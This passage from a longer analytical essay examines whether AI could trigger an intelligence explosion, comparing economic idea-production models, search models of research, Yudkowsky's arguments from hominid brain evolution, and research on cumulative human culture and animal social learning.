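so growth accelerates through numbers alone if 3λ is greater than β. With λ = 1 and β = 0 it accelerates strongly. With λ = 1 and β = 3 the two terms cancel and growth merely stays constant. In that case better researchers, or a larger share of people doing research, would have to explain why growth sped up. If land's share is only a tenth, which Kremer considers when he lets capital accumulate as well, the 3 becomes a 10 and numbers suffice again. The record of past acceleration therefore cannot show whether minds stayed the same.

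### Enough weak researchers replace any strong one

In the idea production function, *q* and *L* appear only as a product. A hundred baseline researchers therefore produce the same rate of progress as ten researchers who are each ten times better, or one who is a hundred times better, whatever the values of λ and β. In this equation, Hanson's extra workers and Yudkowsky's better minds both raise the same quantity, *qL*.

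Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that under the standard equation, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli calls this implausible and instead proposes a model in which AI systems must become able to do more kinds of research task, as well as doing each one more efficiently.

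A small change to the equation also breaks the equivalence. The standard form applies the duplication exponent to the product *qL*, so a better researcher duplicates as much extra work as an extra researcher would. But duplication arises when people work separately on the same problem, and one person who thinks better need not cause any. Suppose the exponent applied only to numbers:

dA/dt = δqL^λ A^(1−β)

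With λ = 1/2, doubling the number of researchers would raise progress by 41%, while doubling their quality would raise it by 100%. Matching a tenfold gain in quality would take a hundred times as many researchers. Trammell and Korinek suggest that λ might be higher for AI, because adding human researchers means adding separate brains that communicate slowly, whereas a laboratory could spend more on one larger, better-connected system.

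### A single gain in quality

With the standard equation, the growth rate can stay constant only if research effort rises just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of ideas. Effort contributes λ times the growth of *qL*, and difficulty subtracts β times the growth of *A*. Setting the two equal gives steady growth:

g = λ(growth of L + growth of q)/β

With λ = 1 and β = 3, technology grows by 1% a year if the number of researchers rises by 3% a year and their quality stays the same. If quality also rises by 1.5% a year, technology grows by 1.5% a year. A permanent rise in growth therefore needs quality to keep rising, and Romer's ceiling on human capital suggests that schooling alone cannot raise quality forever.

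If a one-time reform instead makes every researcher 10% better, growth at first rises from 1% to 1.1% a year. Technology then rises above its old path, so further ideas become harder to find sooner and the extra growth fades. In the steady state, *A* is proportional to (qL)^(λ/β), so the reform eventually raises technology by a factor of 1.1^(1/3), or about 1.032, relative to its old path.

| Years after the reform | Growth per year | Technology compared with the old path |
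|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10% | the same |
| 23 | 1.05% | 1.6% higher |
| 50 | 1.02% | 2.5% higher |
| 100 | 1.00% | 3.1% higher |
| Long run | 1.00% | 3.2% higher |

Half of the extra growth disappears within 23 years, so a historian who looked only at the first two decades could easily mistake the reform's effect for a lasting change in the growth rate. With Romer's β = 0, growth would stay at 1.1%, and technology would be about 10% ahead after a century, with the lead still widening. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, makes the same distinction for population. Its size generally affects either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income, depending on the model.

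Repeated gains can keep growth high for a long time, even though the effect of each one fades. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, Jones (2002) argued that rising education and research intensity had put the American economy far from its steady state. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) concluded that American growth had run well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years. He attributes this to the same two causes and to better use of people and resources. Growth could slow markedly once these gains run out, though he thinks that finding missed talent or using AI as researchers could raise it.

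### Quality that rises with technology

The case that matters for recursive self-improvement is one in which better technology itself makes researchers better. Let θ, the feedback strength, be the percentage rise in quality that follows from a 1% rise in technology, so that *q* is proportional to A^θ. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate becomes

g ∝ A^(λθ−β)

If λθ is greater than β, each advance in technology raises the growth rate. If they are equal, growth is steady. If λθ is smaller, growth slows towards zero, even though the researchers keep improving.

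The next table takes λ = 1 and β = 3 again and starts each case at 1% growth.

| Feedback strength θ | Years to double technology | Years to double it again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 233 | 1,867 |
| 1 | 150 | 600 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 69 | 69 |
| 4 | 50 | 25 |

At θ = 4 each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity after a hundred years. At θ = 2 the second doubling takes twice as long as the first, even though a 1% advance in technology makes every researcher 2% better.

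The result also shows how much Yudkowsky's argument depended on an assumption about difficulty. An explosion requires the exponent *a* in dy/dt = y^a to exceed 1. Here *a* = 1 + λθ − β, so the slightest feedback is enough only if β is zero. If λ = 1 and β = 3, a feedback of 0.1 raises *a* only from −2 to −1.9.

Feedback too weak to cause acceleration can still raise growth for good if researcher numbers are also growing. The steady rate becomes

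g = λ(growth of L)/(β − λθ)

so with numbers growing at 3% a year, technology grows at 1% when θ = 0, at 1.5% when θ = 1 and at 3% when θ = 2. Trammell and Korinek reach a matching result for a different mechanism. They suppose that machines do the research and that their number rises in step with output. Growth then depends on the same formula with θ = 1, and on a ratio of λ to β of one-third, automating research raises steady growth by half. In their case the feedback runs through numbers, as it did for Kremer's farmers.

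Estimates of β/λ, the threshold that θ must pass, differ widely. Kremer derived λ = 6/5 and β = 3/5, which give a threshold of only 0.5, from his account of earlier history and from twentieth-century growth of 2% a year in productivity and 1% in population. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, based on measured falls in research productivity, that implies a threshold of 3, the value used in the examples above. They also cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that the average ability of researchers declined as research took in a larger share of the population. Allowing for this lowers the threshold to about 1.7. Kremer's figure is probably too low, because he treated modern growth as a steady state that population alone sustains, whereas Jones attributes part of it to better education and a larger share of people doing research.

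These estimates also do not easily separate θ from β. If a study counts researchers without measuring their quality, any past improvement in quality makes ideas look easier to find than they were. An apparent β of 3 might come from a true β of 4 and a θ of 1. This is Hanson's objection in algebraic form. If people had been improving their methods all along, the historical estimate of β already includes the benefit of those improvements, and AI would speed up growth only if its θ were higher than the past one. In this example, its θ would have to be higher by more than 3 for progress to accelerate with a fixed number of researchers. A historical record with no explosion therefore does not show that θ was zero.

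The same condition appears under other names in recent work on AI. Tadepalli includes a version of it, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write it as a single ratio that must exceed 1.

### When only the best idea counts

The standard equation adds up everyone's effort, which suits research in which every contribution helps. Other research is more like a search, where a hundred failed attempts and one success are worth the same as the success alone. The economist Samuel Kortum modelled growth along these lines in *A Model of Research Patenting and Productivity Growth* to explain why American research employment and productivity had both grown while the rate of patenting stayed roughly flat. He suggested that patentable inventions become harder to discover as the techniques in use improve, and that each invention improves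 those techniques by some percentage. His later article, *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), reports that the number of private-sector researchers grew by nearly 5% a year from the early 1950s.

A search model can explain the flat patenting. Suppose each piece of research draws a new technique at random, and people use it only if it beats the best one so far. After *n* independent draws, each is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest is a new record is 1/*n*. If the total number of draws for a product rises by 5% a year, new records arrive about once every twenty years, however large the research effort becomes.

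The size of the improvements depends on how the quality of ideas varies. Suppose it follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and measure it in standard deviations from the mean. The median best of *n* draws is the value *x* for which all *n* draws have an even chance of falling below *x*:

Φ(x)^n = 1/2

where Φ(x) is the share of single draws that fall below *x*. For 100 draws, Φ(x) must be 0.5^(1/100), or 0.9931, which puts *x* at 2.46 standard deviations above the mean.

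If the researchers improve so that their average idea is one standard deviation better, the median best of 100 ideas rises to 3.46. Only about 0.027% of the old researchers' ideas are that good, so they would need roughly 2,600 ideas, or 26 times as many, for an even chance of matching it.

| Draws before the change | Median best, in standard deviations | Extra draws that match a rise of one standard deviation in the mean |
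|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 11 times as many |
| 100 | 2.5 | 26 times as many |
| 10,000 | 3.8 | 92 times as many |
| 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 246 times as many |

In the standard equation, a given gain in researcher quality always has the same effect as multiplying the number of researchers by a fixed factor. In this model, that factor rises with the size of the research effort, because a large group has already found the ideas that are easy for it, and each new step lies further out in the tail of the bell curve.

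Suppose, for illustration, that the outstanding researcher's average idea in Tadepalli's example is four standard deviations better than a student's. Students would need about 22,000 ideas for an even chance of matching one of the researcher's typical ideas, and about 13 billion to match the best of 100. Enough weak researchers could still replace a strong one in principle, but the number needed can exceed the population of the Earth.

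Feedback from ideas to researchers' ability sustains steady progress only if each gain passes on in full, and acceleration needs more than that. Suppose 100 researchers each draw one idea per round, and the best one raises the mean quality of ideas in the next round. If the mean rises by half as much as the best idea has, progress stalls at about 4.9 standard deviations above the starting point, apart from lucky draws. If it rises by the full amount, the group advances by about 2.5 standard deviations every round without limit.

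### Which assumptions separate the models

Which of the two models fits better depends partly on whether researchers' contributions add up. They mostly do in cleaning data, testing components and checking proofs, so output in these tasks grows roughly in proportion to the number of people. Finding the one design or conjecture that opens up a field is more like a search, where contributions add up less. Research involves both kinds of work, and we can't tell how much of each from aggregate growth figures.

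The shape of the distribution matters just as much. Under a bell curve, the number of draws that a better researcher is worth grows with scale. If the number of ideas instead falls off exponentially with quality, raising the mean by one standard deviation is worth about 2.7 times as many draws at any scale, so quality again acts as a fixed multiplier on the number of researchers, as in *qL*. An exponential tail also gives the same average gain for every doubling of draws, while under a bell curve the gains shrink. At the other extreme, if some ideas lie beyond a weak researcher's range, no number of weak researchers will find them. Data on ordinary inventions are little help in determining which case holds, because the models differ most over the rarest ideas.

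The calculation also assumes that the draws are independent. People with the same training tend to have the same ideas, and copies of one AI system might resemble one another even more closely. If half of the variation in the quality of ideas were shared by the whole group, matching a rise of one standard deviation would take roughly 130 times as many draws, rather than 26 times. The group must also be able to recognise its best idea. If testing is slow or unreliable, the extra draws lose much of their value, but a higher average quality of ideas keeps its value even when no one can tell which idea is best.

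Both models leave out how researchers combine one another's ideas. On his web page *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, Jones introduces a 2023 article by noting that new ideas are often combinations of existing ones. Twenty techniques can be combined in about a million ways and forty in about a trillion, so the supply of possible ideas can grow far faster than the number of people available to try them. Trammell and Korinek cite an argument by Ajay Agrawal and colleagues that ideas get harder to find partly because a human brain cannot consider large combinations at once. If so, a mind that could consider larger combinations would face a lower β. Its advantage would grow as technology advanced, so no fixed value of *q* could represent it.

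## The evolution of the human brain

Before AI, only natural selection had redesigned the organ that does the thinking. Over several million years it turned the brains of early hominids, the branch of apes that led to humans, into those of *Homo sapiens*. This history is Yudkowsky's main evidence that minds do not get harder to improve as they get better.

### How much the brain changed

Hominid brains grew about fivefold in five million years, according to Yudkowsky's blog post *Hard Takeoff* (2008). Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, his longest treatment of the subject, puts the increase at fourfold. Either figure means a doubling every two to two and a half million years, roughly fifteen times as fast as the growth Hanson used for the largest animal brains. Yudkowsky's other figures depend on the animal he compares with humans:

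| Humans compared with | Whole brain | Prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| A typical primate of human size (2008) | 3 times | 6 times |
| A chimpanzee (2013) | 4 times | 6 times |

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain's outer layer, supports planning and self-control. If the human cortex is four times as large as a chimpanzee's and the prefrontal part is six times as large, then the prefrontal share of the cortex is one and a half times as large in humans. Anatomists dispute whether the human share is larger, partly because they disagree about where the region ends in each species. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues, who count brain cells directly, found that the prefrontal region holds about the same share of cortical neurons in humans as in other primates. They count a little under the hundred billion neurons that Yudkowsky assumes for the whole human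 brain. That is several times a chimpanzee's total and about what they would expect of a primate brain that size.

Yudkowsky thinks brain size explains little of the difference in ability. If enlarging an early hominid's brain fourfold had been enough to produce a human, he argues, evolution would have done so much sooner, because organ sizes can change quickly under strong selection. He therefore credits most of the difference to better algorithms for processing information. But the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and a larger brain spreads only if its benefits outweigh the extra energy it needs. Brains may instead have grown slowly because extra thinking was not yet useful enough.

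### The case for steady returns

If minds became harder to improve as they got better, each step should have taken much longer than the one before. Yudkowsky uses three markers: *Australopithecus*, *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. About 3.2 million years separate the first two, and 1.8 million years separate *erectus* from people today. If each step had taken ten times as long as the last, the second interval would have been 32 million years.

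He anticipates the objection that these markers are arbitrary, since nobody has measured how much ability hominids gained between them. He replies that brain sizes, tools, campfires and throat shapes suited to speech all seem to have advanced at a steady or slightly rising pace, though he admits that this argument is partly hand-waving.

Yudkowsky's argument from energy is more careful. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking were worth little, selection would favour a smaller brain that did the old amount of work. Hominid brains grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper to run, for example, people may use so much more of it that they spend more in total. The argument rules out sharply diminishing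 returns while brains were growing, but, as he says, it does not show how large the returns were.

He then asks what would happen if a mind took over the work of selection and improved itself. Let *S* be the total selection, or other search for better designs, that has gone into a mind, and let its ability be I = S^r. Returns are steady if *r* is 1 and diminishing if it is smaller. If the mind does the searching, *S* grows at a rate equal to *I*, and so

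dI/dt = r × I^(2 − 1/r)

This has the same form as the feedback equation dy/dt = y^a, with *a* = 2 − 1/r.

| Returns to selection, *r* | Feedback exponent, *a* | Progress of a self-improving mind |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | Constant speed |
| 3/4 | 2/3 | Speeds up, but by a falling percentage |
| 1 | 1 | Exponential |
| 2 | 3/2 | Infinite in a finite time |

Steady returns therefore give exponential growth, and an explosion in the strict sense needs increasing returns. Yudkowsky calls the historical curve "linear or moderately superlinear", which is consistent with either. Exponential growth could still be very fast if the mind searched much faster than natural selection does.

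### Rising selection and mate choice

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky described the selection pressure on hominid brains as constant. By 2013 he thought it had almost certainly risen. The more hominids did with their brains, the more their success depended on having good ones. A simple form of Price's equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory, shows the effect:

change in a trait's average = Cov(fitness, trait) / average fitness

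Fitness here is the number of surviving offspring, and the covariance (Cov) measures how strongly fitness and the trait vary together. The formula assumes that offspring resemble their parents. Once brains affect who has children, the covariance rises and brains evolve faster, although selection works as it did before.

Rising selection pressure makes the fossil record harder to interpret. Suppose ability grew at a constant rate while the pressure on brains rose in proportion to time. Total selection would then have grown with the square of time, and ability only with the square root of total selection. This corresponds to *r* = 1/2, at which a mind that redesigned itself would improve at a constant rate.

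Yudkowsky replies that if the advantage from each improvement had shrunk severely, brains would have almost stopped evolving, because mutations with smaller advantages are less likely to spread and take longer to do so. A new mutation with a fitness advantage of *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, which takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes 768 generations to do so. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the spread takes nearly 7,700 generations.

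But this formula is about numbers of children, while his conclusion is about ability. Each improvement could have added less ability than the one before and still spread, as long as the same gain in ability had come to bring more children. Yudkowsky grants that this can happen through mate choice. In runaway sexual selection, people prefer partners who seem clever, so clever people have more children. The children tend to inherit both the cleverness and the preference, so the competition becomes fiercer. Being slightly cleverer than one's rivals then brings many more children. A machine working on a scientific problem gains no such advantage from being slightly better.

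Mate choice is thus a real way for minds to influence the evolution of brains, and it could have sped up that evolution considerably. This weakens the fossil record as a guide to self-improving machines, because part of the speed would have come from a reward that machines do not receive. Cultural learning could have had a similar effect, since a good learner gains more when there is more to learn from others. Yudkowsky thinks only a "baroque interpretation" of the record could find diminishing returns in it. That seems too dismissive, given how much people's survival depends on what they learn from one another.

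### Observer selection and a favourable run

Another objection is that people can only observe a planet where intelligence evolved, so evolving it may have been extraordinarily difficult even though it happened here. Yudkowsky answers with a result of Hanson's, using the example of lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks. Even the easiest lock takes ten hours on average, but a few lucky people open all five. Among them, a lock that takes a hundred hours on average takes no longer than one that takes ten, because only those who were quick at every lock finish. Very hard steps in evolution should therefore appear spread out across the planet's history, however hard each one is.

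If life on Earth passed five such steps in the 3.8 billion years since the first cells, the chance that a given step took less than five million years is under 1%. The chance is about 6% for fifty million years, the time Yudkowsky allows between mouse-like ancestors and humans. He concludes that evolving humans from those ancestors was probably about as hard as it looks, and that any hidden barrier came earlier. The calculation depends on a simplified model of evolution, but it is a good answer to the objection about planets.

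It does not deal with the same objection applied to lineages. Chimpanzees and humans started from the same ancestor and had the same amount of time, but chimpanzee brains changed far less. People pay special attention to hominids because they descend from them, so they are studying the one primate lineage in which conditions kept favouring larger brains. Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson, arguing that with diminishing returns, rival species should mostly have caught up, just as millions of species are poisonous and none has far better poisons than all the others. This assumes that the rivals were under similar pressure. If only one lineage was, it could get far ahead even with diminishing returns.

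Brain growth also seems to have ended. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people today, and Yudkowsky infers that there has been no strong selection for larger brains as such in very recent evolutionary history. Difficult births may have limited head size, but he doubts that this limit was strict, since some people have larger heads than average without harming their mothers. He accepts that either greater ability stopped leading to more children or larger brains stopped adding much ability. As an example of high ability without a large family, he cites the mathematician John von Neumann, often called the cleverest person of his time, who had only one child. But this weak link between ability and family size also weakens his own inference, because if the end of brain growth does not show that ability had run into diminishing returns, the earlier growth does not rule them out.

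### Many small changes or a new design

In his interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said that the literature on human uniqueness traces culture and language to several modest improvements in the brain, without any clear difference in architecture. Yudkowsky agrees that human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains. He argues that this is because evolution has to build complicated machinery in order. If gene B helps only those who already have gene A, selection cannot favour B until A is common, so a few hundred thousand generations were not enough to produce a whole new organ.

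They disagree about why such small changes mattered so much. *Hard Takeoff* suggests a threshold, beyond which a few last adjustments turned a passable design into an extremely capable one. Yudkowsky's candidates include the brain's ability to model or control itself. One possible hint he mentions is that human artefacts suddenly became more sophisticated some tens of thousands of years ago. He calls the evidence light, since several million years also leave time for a long cascade of changes, each making the next one useful. He adds that people may simply have become more curious.

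Alternatively, the changes may have mattered because they let people pass on what they knew. That would be a one-time gain, and Yudkowsky sets out the case for it at length before rejecting it. One way to put numbers on his example is to suppose that a fraction *c* of each person's thinking adds up, so that *N* people achieve 1 + cN times as much as one person. A hundred million people then achieve no more than one person if *c* is zero, and about a million times as much if *c* is 1%. Raising *c* from 1% to 100% brings only a further hundredfold gain. Under these assumptions, even a thousand minds that shared their thoughts perfectly would achieve far less than humanity.

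He doubts that such a young species can be almost all the way across any threshold of this kind. He adds that in a sense every gain happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet new gains have kept coming. He expects further thresholds in abilities humans clearly lack, such as copying skills directly between minds or rewriting their own code. These are reasonable guesses about designs that do not exist yet, and the history of the brain cannot confirm them.

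### Changes since the start of farming

Yudkowsky claims that earlier growth transitions happened with unchanged brains. The claim covers roughly the last ten thousand years, or 400 generations of 25 years each. By his own formula, a new mutation with a 3% advantage would need much longer than that to spread through a population of 100,000. Ten thousand years was too little time for selection to build new brain machinery, but enough to make existing variants more or less common.

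Yudkowsky writes that he was "shocked" by a 2007 claim from John Hawks and colleagues that human genetic change had become up to a hundred times faster since farming began. He suspects that many of the changes helped people digest milk and wheat or adapted their skin to different latitudes. But he accepts that genetic evolution, as well as accumulated knowledge, may explain some of humanity's gains in this period.

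Ancient DNA allows a more direct test. Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues, who first reported their results in 2024, used genomes from thousands of people who lived in Europe and western Asia over more than ten thousand years. Migration and chance can also make a variant more common, so they looked for variants that kept moving in one direction after allowing for how closely the people were related. They found many, and some of those that had become more common are associated with longer schooling, higher income and better test results in living people.

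To study a trait that depends on many variants, geneticists add them up into a score:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ... + βₙxₙ

Here *x* is the number of copies of a variant that a person carries (none, one or two), and β is the variant's estimated effect. A steady rise in the average score, beyond what migration and chance would produce, is evidence that selection acted on some of these variants or on others inherited with them. Such a rise does not show that people became better at thinking. Researchers estimate the effects in living people, in societies with schools and salaries, and the estimates can partly reflect the families those people grew up in. The same variant may also affect health, temperament or the age at which people have children, and selection may have acted on any of these. The score also leaves out changes in nutrition, disease and upbringing, which could have raised or lowered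 actual ability.

Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues used skulls to argue in 2021 that human brains had shrunk within the last few thousand years, perhaps because people in complex societies could rely on knowledge held by others. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no such decline. They objected that the skulls were spread very unevenly over time, with a large share of them recent. Even a real decline would be weak evidence of a change in ability. Yudkowsky puts the correlation between brain size and IQ among living people at around 0.3, so size accounts for about 9% of the variation in scores.

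The economic historian Gregory Clark made the most direct claim about growth. He used records of British merchants and shopkeepers to argue that conscientious people prospered and had more children. If the children inherited the trait, some genetic change probably contributed to the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky calls this "only a small caveat" to the obvious explanation that the intervening centuries gave people time to make discoveries that had to come one after another.

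The size of the caveat depends on numbers that nobody has for the period. Suppose parents, counted once for each child they raised, were 0.05 standard deviations more conscientious than average, and children inherited 40% of this difference. After 20 generations, or about 500 years, the average would have risen by 0.4 standard deviations. A typical person would then be as conscientious as someone at the 66th percentile 500 years earlier, which could matter to an economy. But demographic records cannot easily separate what children inherited through genes from what they gained through money and upbringing.

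Yudkowsky can accept all of this because his claim is about the brain's basic design. He argues that none of the proposed changes comes close to altering a brain of about 1,250 cubic centimetres with its familiar parts and wiring. The distinction is fair, but it means that "unchanged brains" should be read as brains of unchanged design. Selection may still have made inventors more or less able.

### What improved, and who could repeat it

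The brain grew larger and better at processing information, and the capacity to learn from others improved with it. Natural selection produced these changes. Hominids unintentionally influenced them by choosing mates and competing with one another.

For the same reason, the improved minds could not repeat the step. At 25 years to a generation, a single mutation with a 3% advantage takes about 19,000 years to spread through 100,000 people. Yudkowsky points out that a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. He adds that engineers can reach designs that evolution almost never finds, such as the freely rotating wheel, so he expects that whatever was hard for engineers was even harder for selection. Even so, engineers might find the early stages of building a mind far easier than evolution did and the later stages only slightly easier. Yudkowsky admits this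 possibility but sees no evidence for it.

How much growth sped up afterwards depends on the comparison. Hanson got his 150-fold jump for the start of foraging by comparing it with the growth of the largest animal brains. If hominid brains grew fourfold, as Yudkowsky says, they doubled about every 2.5 million years, and the jump from that rate is only about elevenfold. The change to the brain would then be the least dramatic of the three, which would further strengthen Hanson's case against Yudkowsky. But the estimate changes more than tenfold with the choice of animal, so it is weak evidence.

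## Cumulative culture

The design of the human brain has changed little since farming began, yet people can now do far more than the first farmers could. Most of the difference comes from cumulative culture, the skills and knowledge that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. People learn from others how to build a kayak or bake bread, rather than working it out from scratch. If this build-up also makes people better at making discoveries, then culture was improving the improver long before computers existed.

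### How skills build up

Many animals learn from one another, but few of their habits grow more complicated over time. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared human culture to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only one way. One person improves a technique, others copy the improvement, and the next person to improve it starts from there. If people copy badly, the improvement is lost.

Small differences in copying accuracy matter a great deal for long procedures. If a learner gets each step right 95% of the time, a ten-step skill passes intact from one person to the next in 60% of cases. At 99% accuracy, a fifty-step skill passes on just as reliably. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) modelled this process and found that slightly better copying was enough to start a build-up, without any major change in the brain. Combining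 two existing techniques mattered less than accurate copying but more than refining a single technique, and entirely new inventions hardly mattered.

Accurate copying preserves bad techniques as well as good ones, so building up useful skills also requires selecting the better ones. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used mathematical models in the 1980s to show that learners can do this by copying successful or prestigious people. The entry *Cumulative Culture* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls copying those who appear most successful "payoff-biased learning". A learner can copy a good hunter in this way without knowing which of his habits make him successful.

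In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich combined copying errors, selection and group size in one equation. Everyone in a population of *N* tries to copy its most skilled member. The most common result falls short by an amount *m*, but results vary with a spread *v*, and a few learners do better than their model. The change in skill from one generation to the next is then

change in skill = v(0.577 + ln N) − m

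A larger population makes more attempts, so its best attempt is better. Skill rises if the population is above a threshold and falls if it is below:

N* = e^(m/v − 0.577)

| Difficulty of copying, *m/v* | Smallest population that keeps the skill |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 9 | 4,550 |
| 11 | 33,600 |

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than ten thousand years ago, leaving a population of perhaps 4,000. Its people later stopped making bone tools. At *m/v* = 9, a population of 4,000 would lose only 0.13*v* of skill a generation, too little for anyone to notice within a lifetime.

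In this equation, becoming more skilled does not make a population better at improving its skills, because *m* and *v* stay the same. With a constant population, skill changes by the same amount in every generation. Faster progress requires either more people, which better skills can eventually support (Kremer's loop), or a change in how people learn. If better teaching lowered *m/v* from 9 to 7, the 4,000 islanders would gain 1.87*v* a generation instead of losing 0.13*v*. That would improve the improver without changing anyone's genes.

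Computers can copy software exactly, so *m* would be zero and no skill would be lost. But exact copies do not vary, so *v* would also be zero and the equation would give no progress. Any improvement would have to come from deliberate redesign or some other source of variation.

### The connected population as the improver

Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich extended the argument in 2016. In their account, inventions come from a "collective brain", the whole network of people who learn from one another. New ideas arise through lucky accidents, small improvements and combinations of existing ideas, all of which depend on what other people already know. They point out that several people often reach the same invention independently at about the same time, which suggests that the ingredients were already in circulation. The rate of innovation depends on how many people are in contact, how accurately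 they copy one another, and how much their ideas and habits differ.

If they are right, Yudkowsky is looking in the wrong place when he searches for changes in the individual brain, since a population can become better at inventing while each of its members stays the same. Suppose ten isolated groups of 500 people start copying one another's experts. Each group then learns from the best of 5,000 people instead of the best of 500, which in Henrich's equation adds 2.3*v* to its progress in every generation. The number of people has not changed, so *L* in the idea production function stays the same, and the gain would have to appear as higher quality.

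*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of laboratory work on cultural evolution, reports experimental evidence that cumulative culture is more likely in larger groups and in partially connected ones. A group whose members all see one another's work may settle too early on a single approach, whereas separate groups explore different approaches that can later be combined.

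Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues directly tested the effect of the number of teachers in 2013. Volunteers learned to reproduce a picture with image-editing software and passed on what they knew over ten laboratory generations. Skill improved over the generations when learners could draw on five teachers, but not when they had only one.

Specialisation makes a connected population more capable still. *The origins of human cumulative culture* traces cumulative culture to the way foragers lived. They divided work between the sexes and among individuals, moved often between camps and cooperated with non-relatives. Each person could then carry part of the group's knowledge instead of all of it. *Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation* (Hardy, Krafft and colleagues, 2022) also showed that information can accumulate over generations in a network even when each member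 spends little effort, because members start from the conclusions of the people before them.

The collective brain is partly a metaphor. A person can decide to study a problem and recognise when an answer is wrong, but a population of foragers could do neither as a group. Scientific societies and laboratories later gave groups some of that ability.

### Children, chimpanzees and bumblebees

To study why other animals do not have a ratchet, Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, gave the same kind of puzzle box to groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and children aged three or four. The first stage required sliding a door, the second required pressing a button and sliding the door further, and the third required turning a dial as well. The rewards improved with each stage, from carrot to apple to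 grapes for the animals, and to increasingly attractive stickers for the children.

| Group | Number | Time with the box | Reached stage 2 only | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 35 | 2.5 hours | 4 | 15 |
| Chimpanzees without a trained demonstrator | 33 | 30 hours | 4 | 1 |
| Capuchins, over two years | 22, then 18 | 53 hours | 2 | 0 |

In a second experiment, the researchers trained one female in each of four more chimpanzee groups to solve all three stages, but her companions did little better.

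The children treated the box as a joint activity. They gave one another 23 direct instructions, such as "push that button there", and made 215 spontaneous gifts of stickers they had won. Every child who reached the third stage had received instruction, received gifts or mostly copied others' actions, and at least two of these were true of 86% of them. None were true of seven of the eight children who solved nothing. No chimpanzee or capuchin taught another or gave food away.

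Dean and colleagues also looked for obstacles that might explain the animals' failure and found no good evidence for any. Theft did not discourage solvers, dominant animals did not consistently monopolise the box, and the animals neither ignored low-ranking solvers nor lost interest after the first reward. The researchers concluded that cumulative culture needs teaching, imitation and generosity together.

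Dean and colleagues' evidence for the package is a correlation among 35 children. They argue that a child's own ability cannot explain why other children taught them or gave them stickers. But a sociable child who stayed near the box would have had more practice as well as more advice and stickers. In *Social Learning Mechanisms and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, an experiment in which 700 people in 70 groups built paper aeroplanes, designs sometimes improved even when people lacked sources of information that researchers had thought essential. The children in Dean's experiment had spent three or four years among people who teach, so the experiment cannot show whether the package is inherited or learned. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* discusses whether teaching was a cause or a consequence of cumulative culture.

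Some researchers hold that apes never copy know-how. They think each ape reinvents behaviours it can work out alone, perhaps after others have drawn its attention to the right place or object. In 2024 two teams reported evidence that animals are not limited to behaviours they could invent alone.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, worked with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a Zambian sanctuary. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. None managed it in three months, although some tried hard and each group once broke off the lid. The researchers then trained one female in each group. Over 39 two-hour sessions, 14 of the other 64 learned the trick, all after watching someone succeed at least nine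 times. Watching was far from sufficient, and one chimpanzee saw 406 successes without ever getting a peanut herself.

*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) describes a box in which a bee had to push aside a blue tab before it could push a red tab and reach sugar water. Pushing the blue tab brought no reward. Three colonies failed to open the box in 12 or 24 days, but 5 of 15 bees learned to open it by foraging beside a trained bee for at most 13 hours. The researchers needed two days and a temporary reward under the blue tab to train the demonstrators.

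These results show that animals can learn from one another what none of them discovered alone. But human trainers supplied the discovery in both cases, and no animal added a further step for others to copy. Results with apes also vary by task. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*, four chimpanzees at the same sanctuary failed to learn from human demonstrations. Humans may therefore differ from other animals only in degree, in how reliably they copy and how often someone improves on what they copied. In Henrich's equation, such a difference can be enough, because a population just above the threshold keeps gaining skill indefinitely, while one just below it loses skill.

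### Improvement without understanding

People can refine a tool without knowing why it works. In a 2019 experiment in Lille, students adjusted a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. The wheel had a movable weight on each of its four spokes, and its speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle and where the wheel's balance point was at the start. Each student had five tries and could see the previous student's last two settings and the speeds they produced.

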